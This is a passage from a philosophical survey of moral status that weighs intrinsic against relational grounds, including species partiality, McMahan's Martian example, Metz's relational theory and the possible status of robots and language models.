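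Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any present system has the two powers, and they expect one would have them only if its makers deliberately built them in. They see four options if that happens: we could add sentience to Rawls's conception, abandon the conception, give artificial persons the same rights as human ones, or accept them as persons and work out afresh what we would owe one another. They tentatively favour the last, because artificial persons would differ so much from us in what they need to survive and why they would cooperate.

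The dispute between Singer's followers and Rawls's is a moral one, and each side can hold that its answer applies to everyone. The Rawlsian position is more complicated, because although the two powers are properties of the individual, Rawls uses them to say who is a full member of a society that cooperates on fair terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that an artificial person would share our moral status, which suggests a claim on everybody. Rawls's test by itself settles only what fellow citizens owe the robot. Showing that an agent from outside the society has the same reasons would require a further argument, perhaps from the respect due to anyone who can give and receive justifications.

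Intrinsic accounts also have their own difficulty in drawing a line, because reasoning comes in degrees and, on some views, so does sentience. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes two ways a threshold can fail to be sharp. It is vague if some degrees of the property clearly confer status, others clearly don't, and there is no fact of the matter about those in between. It is arbitrary if we have no sufficient justification for putting it at one degree rather than the next. More evidence about a machine would not solve either problem. If a threshold is arbitrary, two people who knew everything about the machine could put the line in different places without either being mistaken, which is closer to relativity than anything else in these accounts. The paper accepts that thresholds are arbitrary and proposes making less depend on them, so that beings just above and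 just below the line differ only moderately in status. We could then no longer hold both that all persons are equal and that they rank far above every other animal.

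## Special relationships and the reasons of outsiders

If moral status depends only on a being's own capacities, it is hard to explain why we may not treat an adult with a radical cognitive impairment as we treat animals with similar capacities. Some philosophers answer that she is one of us, or somebody's daughter, or a member of our society. On these accounts, a tie between her and particular agents explains why those agents may not kill her, even to save several other people. The accounts usually accept that any being who can reason has full moral status, and they add the tie as a second basis for strong protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the two bases are unrelated.

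### Being of the same species

The widest of these ties is membership of the same species. In 1983 the political philosopher Robert Nozick reviewed Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* and suggested that the members of any species may give one another more weight than a neutral view would. Being human might then command special respect "only from other humans". According to *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn 2017), Nozick recognised that his arguments for this were weak. He also did not mean to license cruelty. He was a vegetarian, and in 1974 he had argued that the extra benefits Americans got from eating animals did not justify eating them.

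Scanlon's remark about beings "of human born" also appeals to a tie. A woman who will never be able to weigh a justification still had a human mother, and Scanlon thinks this gives other human beings a strong reason to accept that their actions must be justifiable to her. To decide whether they are, we ask what a trustee representing her interests could object to, and when we heed those objections we act for her own sake. But our reason to justify our actions to her depends on the tie of birth, and an agent without that tie might not have it.

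Some relations, such as parenthood, matter morally in themselves, but McMahan doubts that membership of the same species is one of them. Belonging to the animal kingdom doesn't seem to matter at all, and belonging to the same race is a bad reason for favouring anyone. Species membership resembles race in being a purely biological relation. It isn't close or personal, as parenthood is, and it doesn't depend on shared values, since people with radical impairments can no more share our values than animals can. Species loyalty might still do some good by making people care for the weakest human beings, but McMahan thinks it does more harm, because very few people benefit from it compared with the animals that suffer when we treat them as mere means.

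In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan added that a nation gives its members a sense of identity, while nobody's sense of identity depends much on being human rather than a rabbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* gives two replies. The first is that human beings move, communicate and react to one another in distinctive ways, and the fellowship this creates can be a basis for partiality without any pride in the species. The second is that we take no pride in our species because we have no rival to compare it with, and might if one appeared. The entry points out that both replies may explain why we favour other human beings without showing that we are right to. If fellowship depended on what matters morally, we would expect to feel more of it towards a thoughtful Martian than towards a human infant who never responds to anyone.

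### Williams on the human prejudice

Bernard Williams defended partiality towards human beings in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He began by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which things are important or unimportant. So people who rescue a human being before a dog need only think that human beings matter more *to us*, not that they matter more absolutely.

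To critics, this sounds like the excuse a racist might give. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains Williams's reply that the two attitudes work differently. Racists and sexists who try to justify themselves usually cite supposed facts about intelligence or character, which turn out to be rationalisations. Someone who runs into a burning house because a human being is inside doesn't usually offer a further reason, or think she needs one.

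A critic may still insist on a further reason, and will probably propose self-consciousness or rationality. Williams asked why those properties should matter. If they matter because we value them, they give no better reason than humanity, which we also value. If they are simply better than what other creatures have, we must imagine that they are being "cheered on by the universe", which again assumes the cosmic point of view.

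Some philosophers try to avoid this by imagining an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who really did so would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu objected that this observer notices only suffering, whereas most utilitarians count happiness too. Grau answers that happiness might be little consolation to someone who felt all the pain in the world. He may be right, but a utilitarian can compare amounts of pleasure and pain without assuming that anyone feels them all at once.

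Williams's essay ends with a fantasy about aliens who are wiser and better than us. They conclude that they would improve the universe by painlessly removing our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams thought that we could resist out of loyalty to our species, much as an ethnic or cultural group may resist assimilation. He knew that such loyalties have often involved lies and violence. But he suspected that people who value only rationality and goodness would have to collaborate with the aliens, or else fall back on something like the human prejudice.

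Savulescu objects that species membership depends on chromosomes or the capacity to interbreed, and that neither has any moral importance. If we discovered that half the people we know were made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind very much. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the biologist's notion of a species has no moral importance. We would still count our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense, which is the sense Williams needed.

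A philosopher's teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise a more serious difficulty. If human beings can judge only from a human point of view, then the judgement that animals matter just as much is also made from that point of view. And if favouring human beings is a form of loyalty, we still have to decide which loyalties are acceptable. Williams showed that one can favour human beings without believing that they have cosmic importance, but a person who does not feel this loyalty could reasonably ask for a further reason to favour them.

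### Family, society and agreement

Other accounts appeal to smaller groups. Bonnie Steinbock holds that a conscious being already has some moral status, and that being someone's child raises it. Eva Kittay makes the stronger claim that being someone's child is enough for full moral status.

Elizabeth Anderson starts from the ability of two parties to adjust to each other. A rat can't do this with most people, so it has no right that most people refrain from killing it. But it might be able to do so with someone who is fond of rats, and could then have a right against that person if further conditions were met. Anderson thinks that the ability to accommodate one another, together with membership of human society, is enough for rights to be left alone and to be helped, though these may be weaker than the rights of full moral status. A being needn't be human to belong to human society, so a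 family dog could have these rights. This is probably too generous to dogs by common-sense standards. Anderson also thinks that what a being has a right to can depend on its kind. A child has a right to learn a language, but even the cleverest chimpanzee does not.

Margaret Gilbert's account bases rights on actual joint commitments. If only the people who make a commitment acquire rights from it, infants have none. If those people can also confer rights on others, they can protect infants, but they could equally protect every animal, or perhaps leave infants out.

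A being's intrinsic properties also seem to help determine which ties can give anyone a reason. McMahan imagines having a pet garden snail called Cecil, whom he loves and thinks of as his best friend. He still couldn't have an important relation with Cecil, because a snail is too simple a creature. An important relation can be one-sided, as in unrequited love, but the other party must still be a suitable object of the feeling.

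### A mother, a stranger and a Martian

McMahan's objection to special relationship accounts applies to all of these ties. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. If a being has moral status, every moral agent has the reasons that make up that status.
2. A special relationship gives reasons only to the agents who stand in it.
3. A Martian does not stand in any such relationship with a human infant.
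4. So no special relationship gives the Martian a reason to spare the infant.
5. So special relationships explain what certain agents owe the infant, and do not explain her moral status.

Suppose that the Martian is a moral agent who could save several other Martians by killing the infant and using her organs. Suppose too that she will never have greater mental capacities than a dog, so that we can set aside the question of potential. She can feel pain, which gives the Martian some reason to spare her, as it would if she were a dog. Most people think we have a much stronger reason not to kill a human being for spare parts, and the dispute is about whether the Martian has that reason too. The table shows who would have it for each tie.

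| The tie | Her mother | An unrelated human | The Martian |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is of the agent's own species | Yes | Yes | No |
| She is the agent's own child | Yes | No | No |
| She and the agent belong to one society and can accommodate each other | Yes | If they share a society | Only if he has joined it |
| The agent has jointly committed to respecting her rights | If she took part | If he took part | Only if he took part |

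If the infant is protected only by a narrower tie, such as being the agent's own child, a man from the next street is as much an outsider as a Martian. We need the Martian only to test the tie of species, because every human being has that tie. McMahan concedes that a Martian's lack of it makes no difference in practice as long as only human beings are moral agents.

We can also reverse the example, so that a human explorer finds a Martian infant whose parents reason as well as we do. If the strong protection comes from sharing a species, the explorer has no more reason to spare this infant than to spare any other animal with similar capacities. Many people who can accept the first result will find this one harder to accept, because it permits humans to kill the infant.

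The argument's second premise is true of ties between the being and the agent, but not of every relational fact, since a drowning man's danger gives a reason to anyone who can help. The third premise would fail if some tie were wide enough to include Martians. Korsgaard's relation between any two strangers who deal with each other might be wide enough, but it probably doesn't cover an infant who can't make or answer demands.

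Williams's general view of reasons casts doubt on the first premise. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her, including her desires, loyalties and commitments. A Martian who was unmoved by human suffering, and would remain unmoved however well he deliberated, would then have no reason to spare either the infant or her mother. If Williams was right, no ground of moral status can guarantee a reason to every possible agent, so intrinsic accounts fail to provide this guarantee just as relational accounts do.

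This helps the relational accounts less than it might seem to. A Martian who already cares about suffering can come to care about her suffering through reasoning, but reflection cannot make him her kinsman. Intrinsic grounds can therefore still give reasons to more agents than relational grounds can. The case for favouring our own species does not depend on Williams's theory either. Grau points out that if some reasons are independent of our motives, a reason for human beings to care about humanity might be one of them.

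### The Martian's remaining reasons

Even without a tie to the infant, the Martian may have a reason to spare her because other people care about her. If he has to respect her mother, he has to give some weight to her mother's love for her and duties to her. McMahan accepts this, and compares it with the reason a Martian would have to be careful with people's pets. On the species account, the reason might be weightier, since he would have to take into account every human being who had a duty to protect her. But he would still be sparing her for those people's sake, so as far as this reason goes, killing the infant would wrong her family rather than the infant herself.

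An infant whose relatives abandon her or die would lose most of this protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability makes this point against accounts that rely on close relatives, but accounts that rely on a wider tie face the same problem if everyone else who shares the tie dies. Suppose that a plague has killed every human being except the infant. The Martian can no longer offend anyone by harming her, so he loses his indirect reason just when she has nobody else to protect her. Even if he should still respect the wishes of the dead, that reason would also be for their sake rather than hers.

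Kittay's view may do better than this. She often expresses it by saying that everyone is some mother's child. Unlike "she is my child," "she is some mother's child" doesn't refer to the person deciding what to do. By Nagel's test, a reason based on it could be agent-neutral, because the principle would be that any agent p has a reason not to kill a being that is some mother's child. The Martian would have this reason too, and he could act on it for the infant's own sake, even though it rests on a fact about her and her mother.

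We would still have to explain why the fact should matter to him. If it matters because her mother would grieve, he is again acting for the mother. If it matters because a child who has been loved can suffer when the love is withdrawn, then his reason seems to come from her capacity to suffer. But Kittay needs the relation itself to make the child worth protecting. It is also unclear what "some mother's child" covers. In the biological sense, it covers a calf as well. If it means a child whom someone has cared for, it may leave out a baby abandoned at birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it unclear whether Kittay and Steinbock think that special relationships can produce impartial reasons.

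The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability more cautiously proposes presuming that human beings have full moral status, whatever their apparent capacities. We tend to underestimate what people with cognitive impairments can understand, and it is terrible to deny someone a status she ought to have. Treating people as though they can respond may also help them respond. Families and professionals report that the longer they spend with someone who at first seemed unreachable, the more they can tell about her wishes and moods. Human beings are well placed to draw one another out because they have similar bodies, gestures and facial expressions.

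This last consideration would give the Martian little reason to spare the infant, since he may have no idea how to smile at a baby. But the risk of error should worry him at least as much as it worries us, because he presumably understands human beings less well. If he held back for fear of wronging the infant, he would be doing it for her sake. The presumption is only a way of dealing with uncertainty, however, so it would give him no extra reason to spare her if he somehow knew that she would never have greater capacities than a dog.

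### Doing without the term "moral status"

A defender of special relationships could also stop claiming to explain moral status. Warren Quinn distinguished rights of respect, which rest on the capacity to will, from rights of humanity, which depend on being a fellow human being. He counted a human organism as a human being only if it had some capacity to learn, so an infant born without the higher brain would probably not qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn may have wanted to explain only a strong right not to be killed. If so, he can drop both the term "moral status" and the idea of impartiality, and McMahan's first premise no longer applies to him.

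Some philosophers would like to drop the term "moral status" for other reasons. Benjamin Sachs argues that it confuses matters, because the real question is which attributes ground which rights. Anita Silvers objects that the usual criteria ignore gradations and undeveloped potential, and so exclude people unjustly. She would prefer an account of justice that brings as many beings as possible into a scheme of social cooperation, without first deciding what they are capable of. Oscar Horta also argues for abandoning the concept, because he thinks it distorts our thinking about how to treat different individuals.

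The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability accepts that claims about moral status may obscure more than they reveal, but argues that the concept isn't empty. Two theories can assign full moral status to the same beings but give them different rights. One might forbid ever using these beings as mere means, while the other allows it in emergencies. The concept also raises a question that a list of attributes and rights could hide. Most people think that everyone above a certain level of rationality has the same rights, however much their rationality differs, and that a small difference at the boundary can have large consequences. This view has to be defended or rejected whether or not we use the term "moral status".

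In any case, the Martian's choice doesn't depend on the word. We can ask whether he has a strong reason, for the infant's own sake, not to use her for spare parts. On the modest reading of Quinn, he has only the reason he would have if she were a dog. Someone who finds this unacceptable has been relying on a moral conviction about the case, which McMahan's first premise only states. Someone who can accept it may say that the infant has a strong right against every human being on earth but not against Martians. That position is coherent, but it implies that the infant's life does not give everyone the same reasons.

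### Not harming and helping

Special relationships might better explain why we should help someone than why we may not kill them. McMahan holds roughly this view. He traces our basic reasons not to kill or harm to intrinsic properties, but thinks that a relation such as kinship can require us to treat someone more generously than we have to treat others.

Clare Palmer developed a divided view of this kind for animals in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010). A horse and a wildebeest can both suffer, so we have a reason not to harm either. But people bred the horse and put it in a field where it can't find its own food, so on Palmer's view they may owe it hay in winter. They didn't make the wildebeest dependent in this way, so she thinks they generally have no duty to pull it out of a flooded river. They might have to help it if they had caused the flood by building a dam.

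Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka take a similar line in *Zoopolis* (2011), but focus more on political membership. They argue that all sentient animals have basic rights not to be killed, confined or tortured. What else we owe them depends on how their lives are connected with ours. Domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, and wild animals as members of communities with their own territory. Animals such as pigeons and urban foxes, which live among us but not under our care, have an intermediate status, something like that of resident foreigners.

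The Martian objection doesn't apply to what these views say about harm. The infant can suffer, so the Martian has a reason, for her sake, not to hurt her. But this reason gives her no more protection than it gives a dog with the same capacities. Donaldson and Kymlicka are content with that, since they want to protect both strongly. Equal protection won't satisfy people who looked to special relationships because they were sure that a human being must have more protection than a dog.

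The line between harming and failing to help can also be hard to draw. A farmer who locks his horse in a stable and then stops feeding it does nothing to the horse on the day it starves. We would still say he killed it, because he had made it depend on him. A passer-by who never learned the horse was there also failed to feed it, but did not kill it. The farmer's relation to the horse helps determine whether he has harmed it, so the two parts of the divided view are not entirely independent.

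The view that only ties give us reasons to assist has the greatest difficulty with strangers who need help. It implies that a hiker who found an abandoned baby on a mountain would have to carry her down only if he had some tie to her. Counting their shared humanity as a tie would bring back all the doubts about species. It seems more natural to say that her need gives a reason to anyone who finds her. McMahan can say this, because his view that we owe our families *more* generous treatment is compatible with owing something to everyone else. A Martian who stepped over a human infant lying face down in a puddle would not have harmed her and would have no tie to her, but few people would say that he had done nothing wrong.

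## Relational properties that may give everyone a reason

The infant in the puddle, like the drowning man, needs help because of where she is, and this seems to give anyone who passes by a reason to help. If relational facts like this can give everyone a reason, a theory of moral status could appeal to them without leaving outsiders free to do as they like.

Delon sets out the individualist case against such a theory as a short argument:

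1. A being's moral status matters to what every agent ought to do.
2. The reasons that make up moral status are agent-neutral.
3. Relational properties cannot give rise to agent-neutral reasons.
4. So relational properties cannot ground moral status.

Delon accepts the first two premises, which come close to defining the term "moral status". Some defenders of special relationships would instead give up the idea that moral status binds everyone. Delon disputes only the premise that relational properties cannot give rise to agent-neutral reasons.

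### Duplicates that differ morally

People who hold that premise often worry about consistency. Delon begins his paper by noting that people name their pet mice and treat them as friends, look after laboratory mice carefully before experimenting on them, and kill the mice they find in the kitchen. If all these mice have the same capacities, the differences in treatment look arbitrary.

Philosophers often express the demand for consistency by saying that moral properties *supervene* on non-moral ones, meaning that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. That other difference can lie in their relations rather than in the things themselves. Suppose that R is the only morally relevant relation among some individuals. On Delon's relational version of the principle, if two of them are exactly alike in themselves but differ morally, they must differ with respect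 to R. For example, if one of two identical twins has lent you money, you owe a debt to her but not to her sister. The loan explains the difference, and the same explanation would apply to any other lender.

Supervenience therefore allows for relational grounds, but it does not show that any particular relation matters, since a racist can consistently favour members of his own race.

A better argument comes from things that are valuable for their own sake because of their rarity or history. Delon mentions the Californian redwoods and Vermeer's paintings. A perfect copy of a Vermeer, painted last week, would lack much of what we value in the original, even if no examination of the canvas could tell them apart. Every visitor to the gallery has the same reason not to slash the original. A relational property therefore gives rise to an agent-neutral reason, which is a counterexample to the premise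 as stated.

The painting isn't an example of moral status, as Delon himself says, because nobody owes it anything. An individualist could therefore defend the narrower premise that relational properties cannot give everyone a reason to act *for a being's own sake*. To refute that premise, Delon needs an example of a being that we can wrong.

### Vulnerability

To be vulnerable is to be open to harm in a certain context. Delon draws on Jennifer McKitrick, who argues that some dispositions are not intrinsic. Visibility, for example, depends on a thing's surroundings, and so does an animal's vulnerability. A hen in a field with foxes is vulnerable even if her exact duplicate on an island without foxes is not. Delon thinks that anyone has a reason to protect a vulnerable animal or child, and that they owe it this protection directly. If so, at least part of the animal's or child's moral status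 rests on a relational property.

Most of his examples are animals that people have bred to remain dependent on them. One of these, the Oncomouse, is a poor example for his purpose because it is a laboratory mouse designed to develop cancer, and a duplicate would also be prone to cancer wherever it lived.

The individualist can give the same reply as in the case of the drowning man. The foxes determine what the hen needs, but her claim to have anyone care about those needs comes from her ability to suffer. Delon's answer depends on his view that a being's moral status consists in certain obligations, rather than being their basis. On that view, whatever changes what everyone owes to a being also changes its status.

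This oddly implies that a woman who waded into a fast river would gain moral status with every step and lose it again on the bank. It seems more natural to say that her status stays the same but requires different things of us in different places. Much of this disagreement is about the word "status", since both sides agree that any bystander should help her because of where she is. A more substantial question is whether a relational fact could ever give everyone a reason to act for the sake of something that could not fare well or badly. Delon doesn't claim that it could. He holds that a being's capacities limit which harms it is vulnerable to, so vulnerability never grounds moral status by itself.

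### Partiality and flourishing

Another of Delon's arguments starts from the special reasons that parents and pet owners have. A mother can look after her daughter only if there are schools and doctors, and if other people accept that she may put her daughter first. So the relationship also gives everyone else a reason to enable the mother to act on her reasons. Delon thinks we owe this to the daughter as well as the mother. Similarly, if a man neglects his cat, he wrongs the cat, and anyone has a reason to prevent this or at least blame him.

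This argument is weaker than the one from vulnerability. A child's need for care can explain why strangers should support her mother, and the child would have that need even if nobody were looking after her. An orphan has at least as strong a claim to support, though she has no parent for us to support. Delon writes that vulnerability generates agent-neutral reasons "more straightforwardly than partiality". He also has to restrict the argument to *reasonable* partiality, because being a pest is a relational property too, and people use it to discount the suffering of rats. He counts special relationships as reasonable grounds for partiality because they help their participants flourish.

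Flourishing becomes central in Delon's later paper, *Relational nonhuman personhood* (2023). He uses "person" for any being to whom we owe duties and whom we wrong if we neglect them, including his cat. He proposes that a being's moral status depends only on the properties and relations that determine which goods are accessible to it and good for it. He considers the objection that this makes status intrinsic again. A pianist got her skill from her teacher, but the skill is now hers alone, and perhaps a pig's need for human company likewise came from its relations with people but now belongs to the pig alone. He replies that what a pig needs to flourish depends on the pig and its surroundings together, and that this is not a claim about causes. For example, a chimpanzee who grew up among people needs some place in a human community, such as a sanctuary, while a wild chimpanzee does not.

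The chimpanzee's case supports the objection better than the reply. Her upbringing gave her the need for a sanctuary, but an atom-for-atom copy of her left in a forest would have the same habits and fears and would need one just as much. Her surroundings still determine whether she can get what she needs. That relational fact matters, but in the same way as the drowning man's danger.

Delon also replies to the charge that relationships give only agent-relative reasons. He owes food and company to his own cat, but he thinks he should also rescue other cats in need and support their adoption, because cats have a place in the communities that people and animals share. He uses Henry Richardson's definition of the moral community as the open-ended set of all persons who can wrong, or be wronged by, one another. A Martian who could wrong a cat would belong to that community, so this relation is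 wide enough to give the Martian a reason. But a theory of moral status should explain who can wrong whom, and membership in this community already depends on the answer. To avoid this circularity, Delon has to rely on what makes the cat's life go well, and much of that depends on what the cat is like.

### Belonging to a rational kind

The nature-of-the-kind argument is also meant to show that a relation can give everyone a reason. It holds that a person who cannot reason has the status of her rational kind. John Finnis, Cohen and Scanlon have all used it. If the kind is a biological species, membership is an actual relation that an individual either has or lacks. McMahan notes that the argument would give Martians the same reason as us, unlike Scanlon's appeal to being "of human born".

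McMahan's examples of the woman without original sin and the outnumbered chimpanzees already cast doubt on the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds difficulties for particular versions of it. If the status comes from belonging to the *human* species, then a radically impaired human being has a higher status than an equally impaired Martian, even if most Martians reason as well as we do. This seems arbitrary, because both belong to a rational species. A defender can answer by extending the status to every species whose normal members are cognitively sophisticated.

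The Superchimps raise a further problem for the revised version. Suppose the enhanced chimpanzees breed only with one another until they form a separate species. One of them is then born with a disability that leaves her with exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. On this account, she has full moral status and an ordinary chimpanzee does not, although the two differ only in species.

The encyclopedia presents a dilemma for accounts that appeal to a rational *kind* instead of a biological one. If an individual can belong to the kind only if she could become rational, many people with severe impairments do not belong. If having the right genes is enough, even when something prevents their usual effect, these people do belong, but genes have no moral importance in themselves.

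None of this supports the premise that relational properties cannot give everyone a reason. The critics object that none of the requirements for membership is morally significant, but they could make the same objection to an intrinsic property such as having a certain blood group. A relational theory might avoid their objections if it relied on a relation whose importance it could explain.

### Babies, dogs and piano lessons

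Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) try to explain why a baby should have a higher moral status than a dog whose mind is just as well developed. In *Person-Rearing Relationships as a Key to Higher Moral Status*, they appeal to the relation between a child and the person bringing her up. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the grounds of moral status sets out the account in some detail.

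They start with a beginner at the piano, who slowly reads a few notes and presses the keys. They suggest seeing this as an incomplete form of piano playing, because she is doing it to master the instrument. A cat walking over the same keys would not be trying to learn the piano. Bringing up a child can similarly change what the child's activities amount to. When a father and his baby take turns smiling, the baby is doing something very simple. But the father is helping her become someone who can reason, and "I smile, then you smile" is a first, incomplete case of following a rule.

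The account requires two background conditions:

- It must be reasonable for the carer to have the child's cognitive sophistication as an end.
- What the child does must be a feasible means to that end.

An ordinary baby meets both conditions. A dog can learn to take turns too, but it can flourish fully without ever reasoning about what to do, so its owner has no good reason to hold it to that standard. In odd circumstances, an owner might reasonably try to make his dog cognitively sophisticated, but nothing the dog did would be a feasible means to that end.

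It is harder to include a person who will never be able to reason, because her carer cannot reasonably aim at something that will not happen. Jaworska and Tannenbaum answer that he can still treat the ability to reason as a standard. His role requires him to have her flourishing as an end, and they think that human flourishing includes developing these capacities. The standard can guide him to the next best aim, such as teaching her to choose between two drinks. Many people with severe impairments can do something towards such an aim.

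The ground here is a capacity, so the child doesn't need an actual carer. An abandoned baby has the capacity, and so does the infant who survives a plague that kills everyone else, so the Martian would still have a reason to spare her for her own sake. Jaworska and Tannenbaum compare it to the capacity to play a squash match, which belongs to the individual player even though she needs an opponent. They infer that the reasons the child's capacity gives are impartial. They claim to have shown only that the baby has a higher moral status than the dog, not that she has *full* moral status.

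In an ordinary baby, the capacity looks intrinsic, or nearly so, because her duplicate would learn from a carer just as she does. But on this account, it is reasonable to hold a person with a radical impairment to the standard of human flourishing only because she is human, and being human may depend on ancestry. A duplicate of her that came into existence by accident, without any parents, would smile back in the same way, but we could not appeal to human flourishing in deciding what to hope for from the duplicate. So the ground of moral status seems to depend on species again in the case that was hardest for intrinsic accounts.

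Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, reject the account. They observe that it needs a theory of flourishing, which will appeal to either a species norm or an intrinsic potential. But a species norm brings back the question of why species matters, and someone who will never be able to reason may not have the potential.

### Metz on the capacity for communal relationships

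Metz (2011) thinks, in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, that earlier relational theories protected too few beings because they relied on actual relations. In Nel Noddings's original ethic of care (1984), we have duties to those who respond, or would respond, to our caring. Metz objects that this leaves out distant people who are starving, wild animals we harm without meeting, and Alzheimer's patients who can no longer respond. If moral status came from actually living in a community, hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement would have none.

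Metz's remedy is to ask what relationships a being is *capable* of. He takes his idea of the relevant relationship, community, from a strand of sub-Saharan moral thought often expressed in the saying "A person is a person through other persons." He divides community into identity and solidarity. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as a "we" and work towards shared ends. They show solidarity when they help one another for the other's sake and are glad or sorry according to how the other fares. Together, these are more or less what English speakers call friendship. On Metz's theory, the more capable a being is of such a relationship with normal human beings, the greater its moral status.

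A being can take part as a *subject*, by identifying with others and caring for them, or as an *object*, by being something that human beings can identify with and care for. Metz gives full moral status to beings that can be both, and partial status to those that can only be objects. A rock can be neither, because nothing makes its existence better or worse for it. On this view, if human beings are by nature much better able to befriend dogs than mice, dogs have a higher status than mice. Small differences in this ability don't affect status. Metz compares degrees of status to orbits, and a cat that is only slightly less companionable than a dog falls into the same orbit, so it has the same status.

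By "capable" he means able without a change in the being's nature. A man who is drunk or asleep is still capable of friendship, and so is one who refuses to sympathise with anybody. Our own ignorance or disgust doesn't lower anyone's status either, since these are only contingent obstacles to befriending them. This clause stops people from denying status to a group merely because they have learned to despise it.

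The theory implies, contrary to what moral individualists believe, that a human being with a radical impairment has a higher status than an animal with the same internal capacities, because we are more able to share a life with her and care for her. It also implies that a newborn has a higher status than a late foetus, since the newborn cries, looks people in the eye and is out in the world with us. But on this theory, a person with a severe mental impairment who can be only an object of friendship has less than full moral status, and so does an extreme psychopath. The theory therefore doesn't give such people the equal protection that someone might turn to relational theories to find.

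Metz argues that we are more capable of befriending human beings who cannot befriend us than of befriending animals, on the grounds that we do much more for these human beings. This is rather weak evidence, because people may do more for them out of a belief that they matter more. Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, gives several further reasons to doubt the theory. Metz defends the theory again in *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status* (2024), restating it in terms of a being's capacity to commune with us, or our capacity to commune with it.

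Metz calls a property intrinsic if it includes no essential connection to any other being. One cannot describe a capacity for friendship without mentioning a possible friend, so on his definition it is relational. By the duplicate test, however, at least the capacity to *be a friend* seems to be intrinsic. If we put a copy of a sociable woman on an empty planet, the copy would still be ready to befriend anyone who arrived.

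The capacity to *be befriended by human beings* is different, because it also depends on what human beings are like. It resembles a key's power to open a particular door, which the key loses if someone changes the lock. If human beings had evolved to befriend fish as easily as they befriend dogs, fish would have a higher moral status on Metz's theory without being any different in themselves. This part of the theory is relational even by the stricter test, and Metz relies on it for most of what he says about animals, infants and people with severe impairments.

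It is unclear whether this capacity gives everyone a reason. The principle that any agent should give weight to a being that humans can befriend does not refer back to the agent. By Nagel's test, the reason is therefore agent-neutral, and a Martian would have it too. But it is hard to say why a Martian should care which beings *humans* can befriend.

Metz discusses intelligent aliens who are friends with one another but cannot be friends with us. He thinks he would have more reason to rescue an alien who could befriend us than one who could not, and he ranks the latter below human beings but above animals. An alien philosopher could write the same theory with "normal aliens" in place of "normal human beings", and then we would rank below the aliens. Metz must either explain why human friendship is the right measure or accept that each theory is true for the species that holds it, which would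 make the reasons agent-relative. He could avoid the problem by counting a capacity for friendship with any beings at all, an amendment he considers but doesn't adopt. This amendment would also raise the status of animals that are companionable only with one another.

### Machines as friends

Metz does not discuss machines in his 2011 paper, but we can work out much of what his theory implies about them. The household robot that keeps its word and revises its plans but feels nothing might think of itself and the family as a "we", share their projects and help them for their own sakes. It could not be glad when they did well, but Metz treats such feelings as only one part of solidarity. So perhaps the robot could be a subject of friendship.

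The robot could be an object only if its life could go better or worse for it. On theories that tie well-being to feeling, it could not, so the family would have a friend whom nobody could benefit. Metz doesn't say what status a being that could only be a subject would have, since he gives full status to beings that can be both subjects and objects and partial status to those that can only be objects. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that some AI systems could have well-being without consciousness, the robot might be able to be both and have full moral status.

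By contrast, the language model that runs for three minutes in constant pain might well have low status. It would have some status, because we could sympathise with it and help it, but we could hardly share a way of life with something that exists so briefly. Someone who starts from sentience would object that whether we can share a way of life with the model has no bearing on how much its pain matters.

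On Metz's theory, a machine's status would not depend on whether anyone is fond of it. A man who loves a robot because he wrongly believes that it has feelings does not make it capable of being a friend. A more troubling case is two machines that run exactly the same software, one in a body with a face and a warm voice and the other in a rack of servers. Normal human beings would find it much easier to identify with the first. Metz might call the rack's appearance a contingent obstacle, like disgust, but he counts a newborn's eye contact and crying in its favour. In a footnote, he asks whether his theory implies that cuter animals have a higher status than ugly ones. The question is more pressing for machines, because a manufacturer could then raise a product's moral status by changing its appearance.

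It is also unclear what a machine's "nature" is. Metz says that a being genetically unable to act for others' sakes cannot be a subject of friendship. Suppose a robot has no concern for anyone, but an engineer could give it such concern with a ten-minute update. We could say that the update would change the robot's nature, or that it would only remove an obstacle. Metz's examples of drunkenness and sleep don't settle which description is right.

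### Warren's seven principles

Jaworska and Tannenbaum try to justify a baby's status by the value of the capacities we credit to adults, and Metz uses one property for everything. Mary Anne Warren gave up the search for a single ground. In *Moral Status* (1997) she proposed seven principles. Three rely on intrinsic properties: we should not harm living things without good reason, we should not be cruel to sentient beings, and moral agents have full and equal basic rights. The other four rely on relations:

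- Human beings who are sentient but are not moral agents have the same rights as moral agents, within the limits of their capacities.
- Living things that matter to their ecosystems, and also species and habitats, may have a stronger status than their intrinsic properties would give them.
- So may animals that belong to a community which they share with human beings.
- Moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status, as far as this is feasible and morally permissible.

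These are actual relations, so they involve no capacity that might turn out to be intrinsic. On Warren's view, a parrot that lives with a family has a stronger status than its duplicate in the forest. She seems to mean that it has this status for everyone, because she treats obligations that come from promises and personal relationships separately. But the likely reasons for a stranger to give the family's parrot extra weight are that it depends on people or that the family loves it. Its dependence is a form of vulnerability, which may well give the stranger a reason to act for the parrot's sake, while the family's love gives him a reason to act for the family's sake.

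The principle about respecting attributions of status most directly turns a local relation into a reason for outsiders. Suppose the people of a valley hold an old grove sacred. A surveyor from the city who thinks it is only timber still has a reason to leave it standing. But the principle applies only within the limits of the other six, so if the valley's people also believed that some of their neighbours were fit to be slaves, she would not have to respect that belief.

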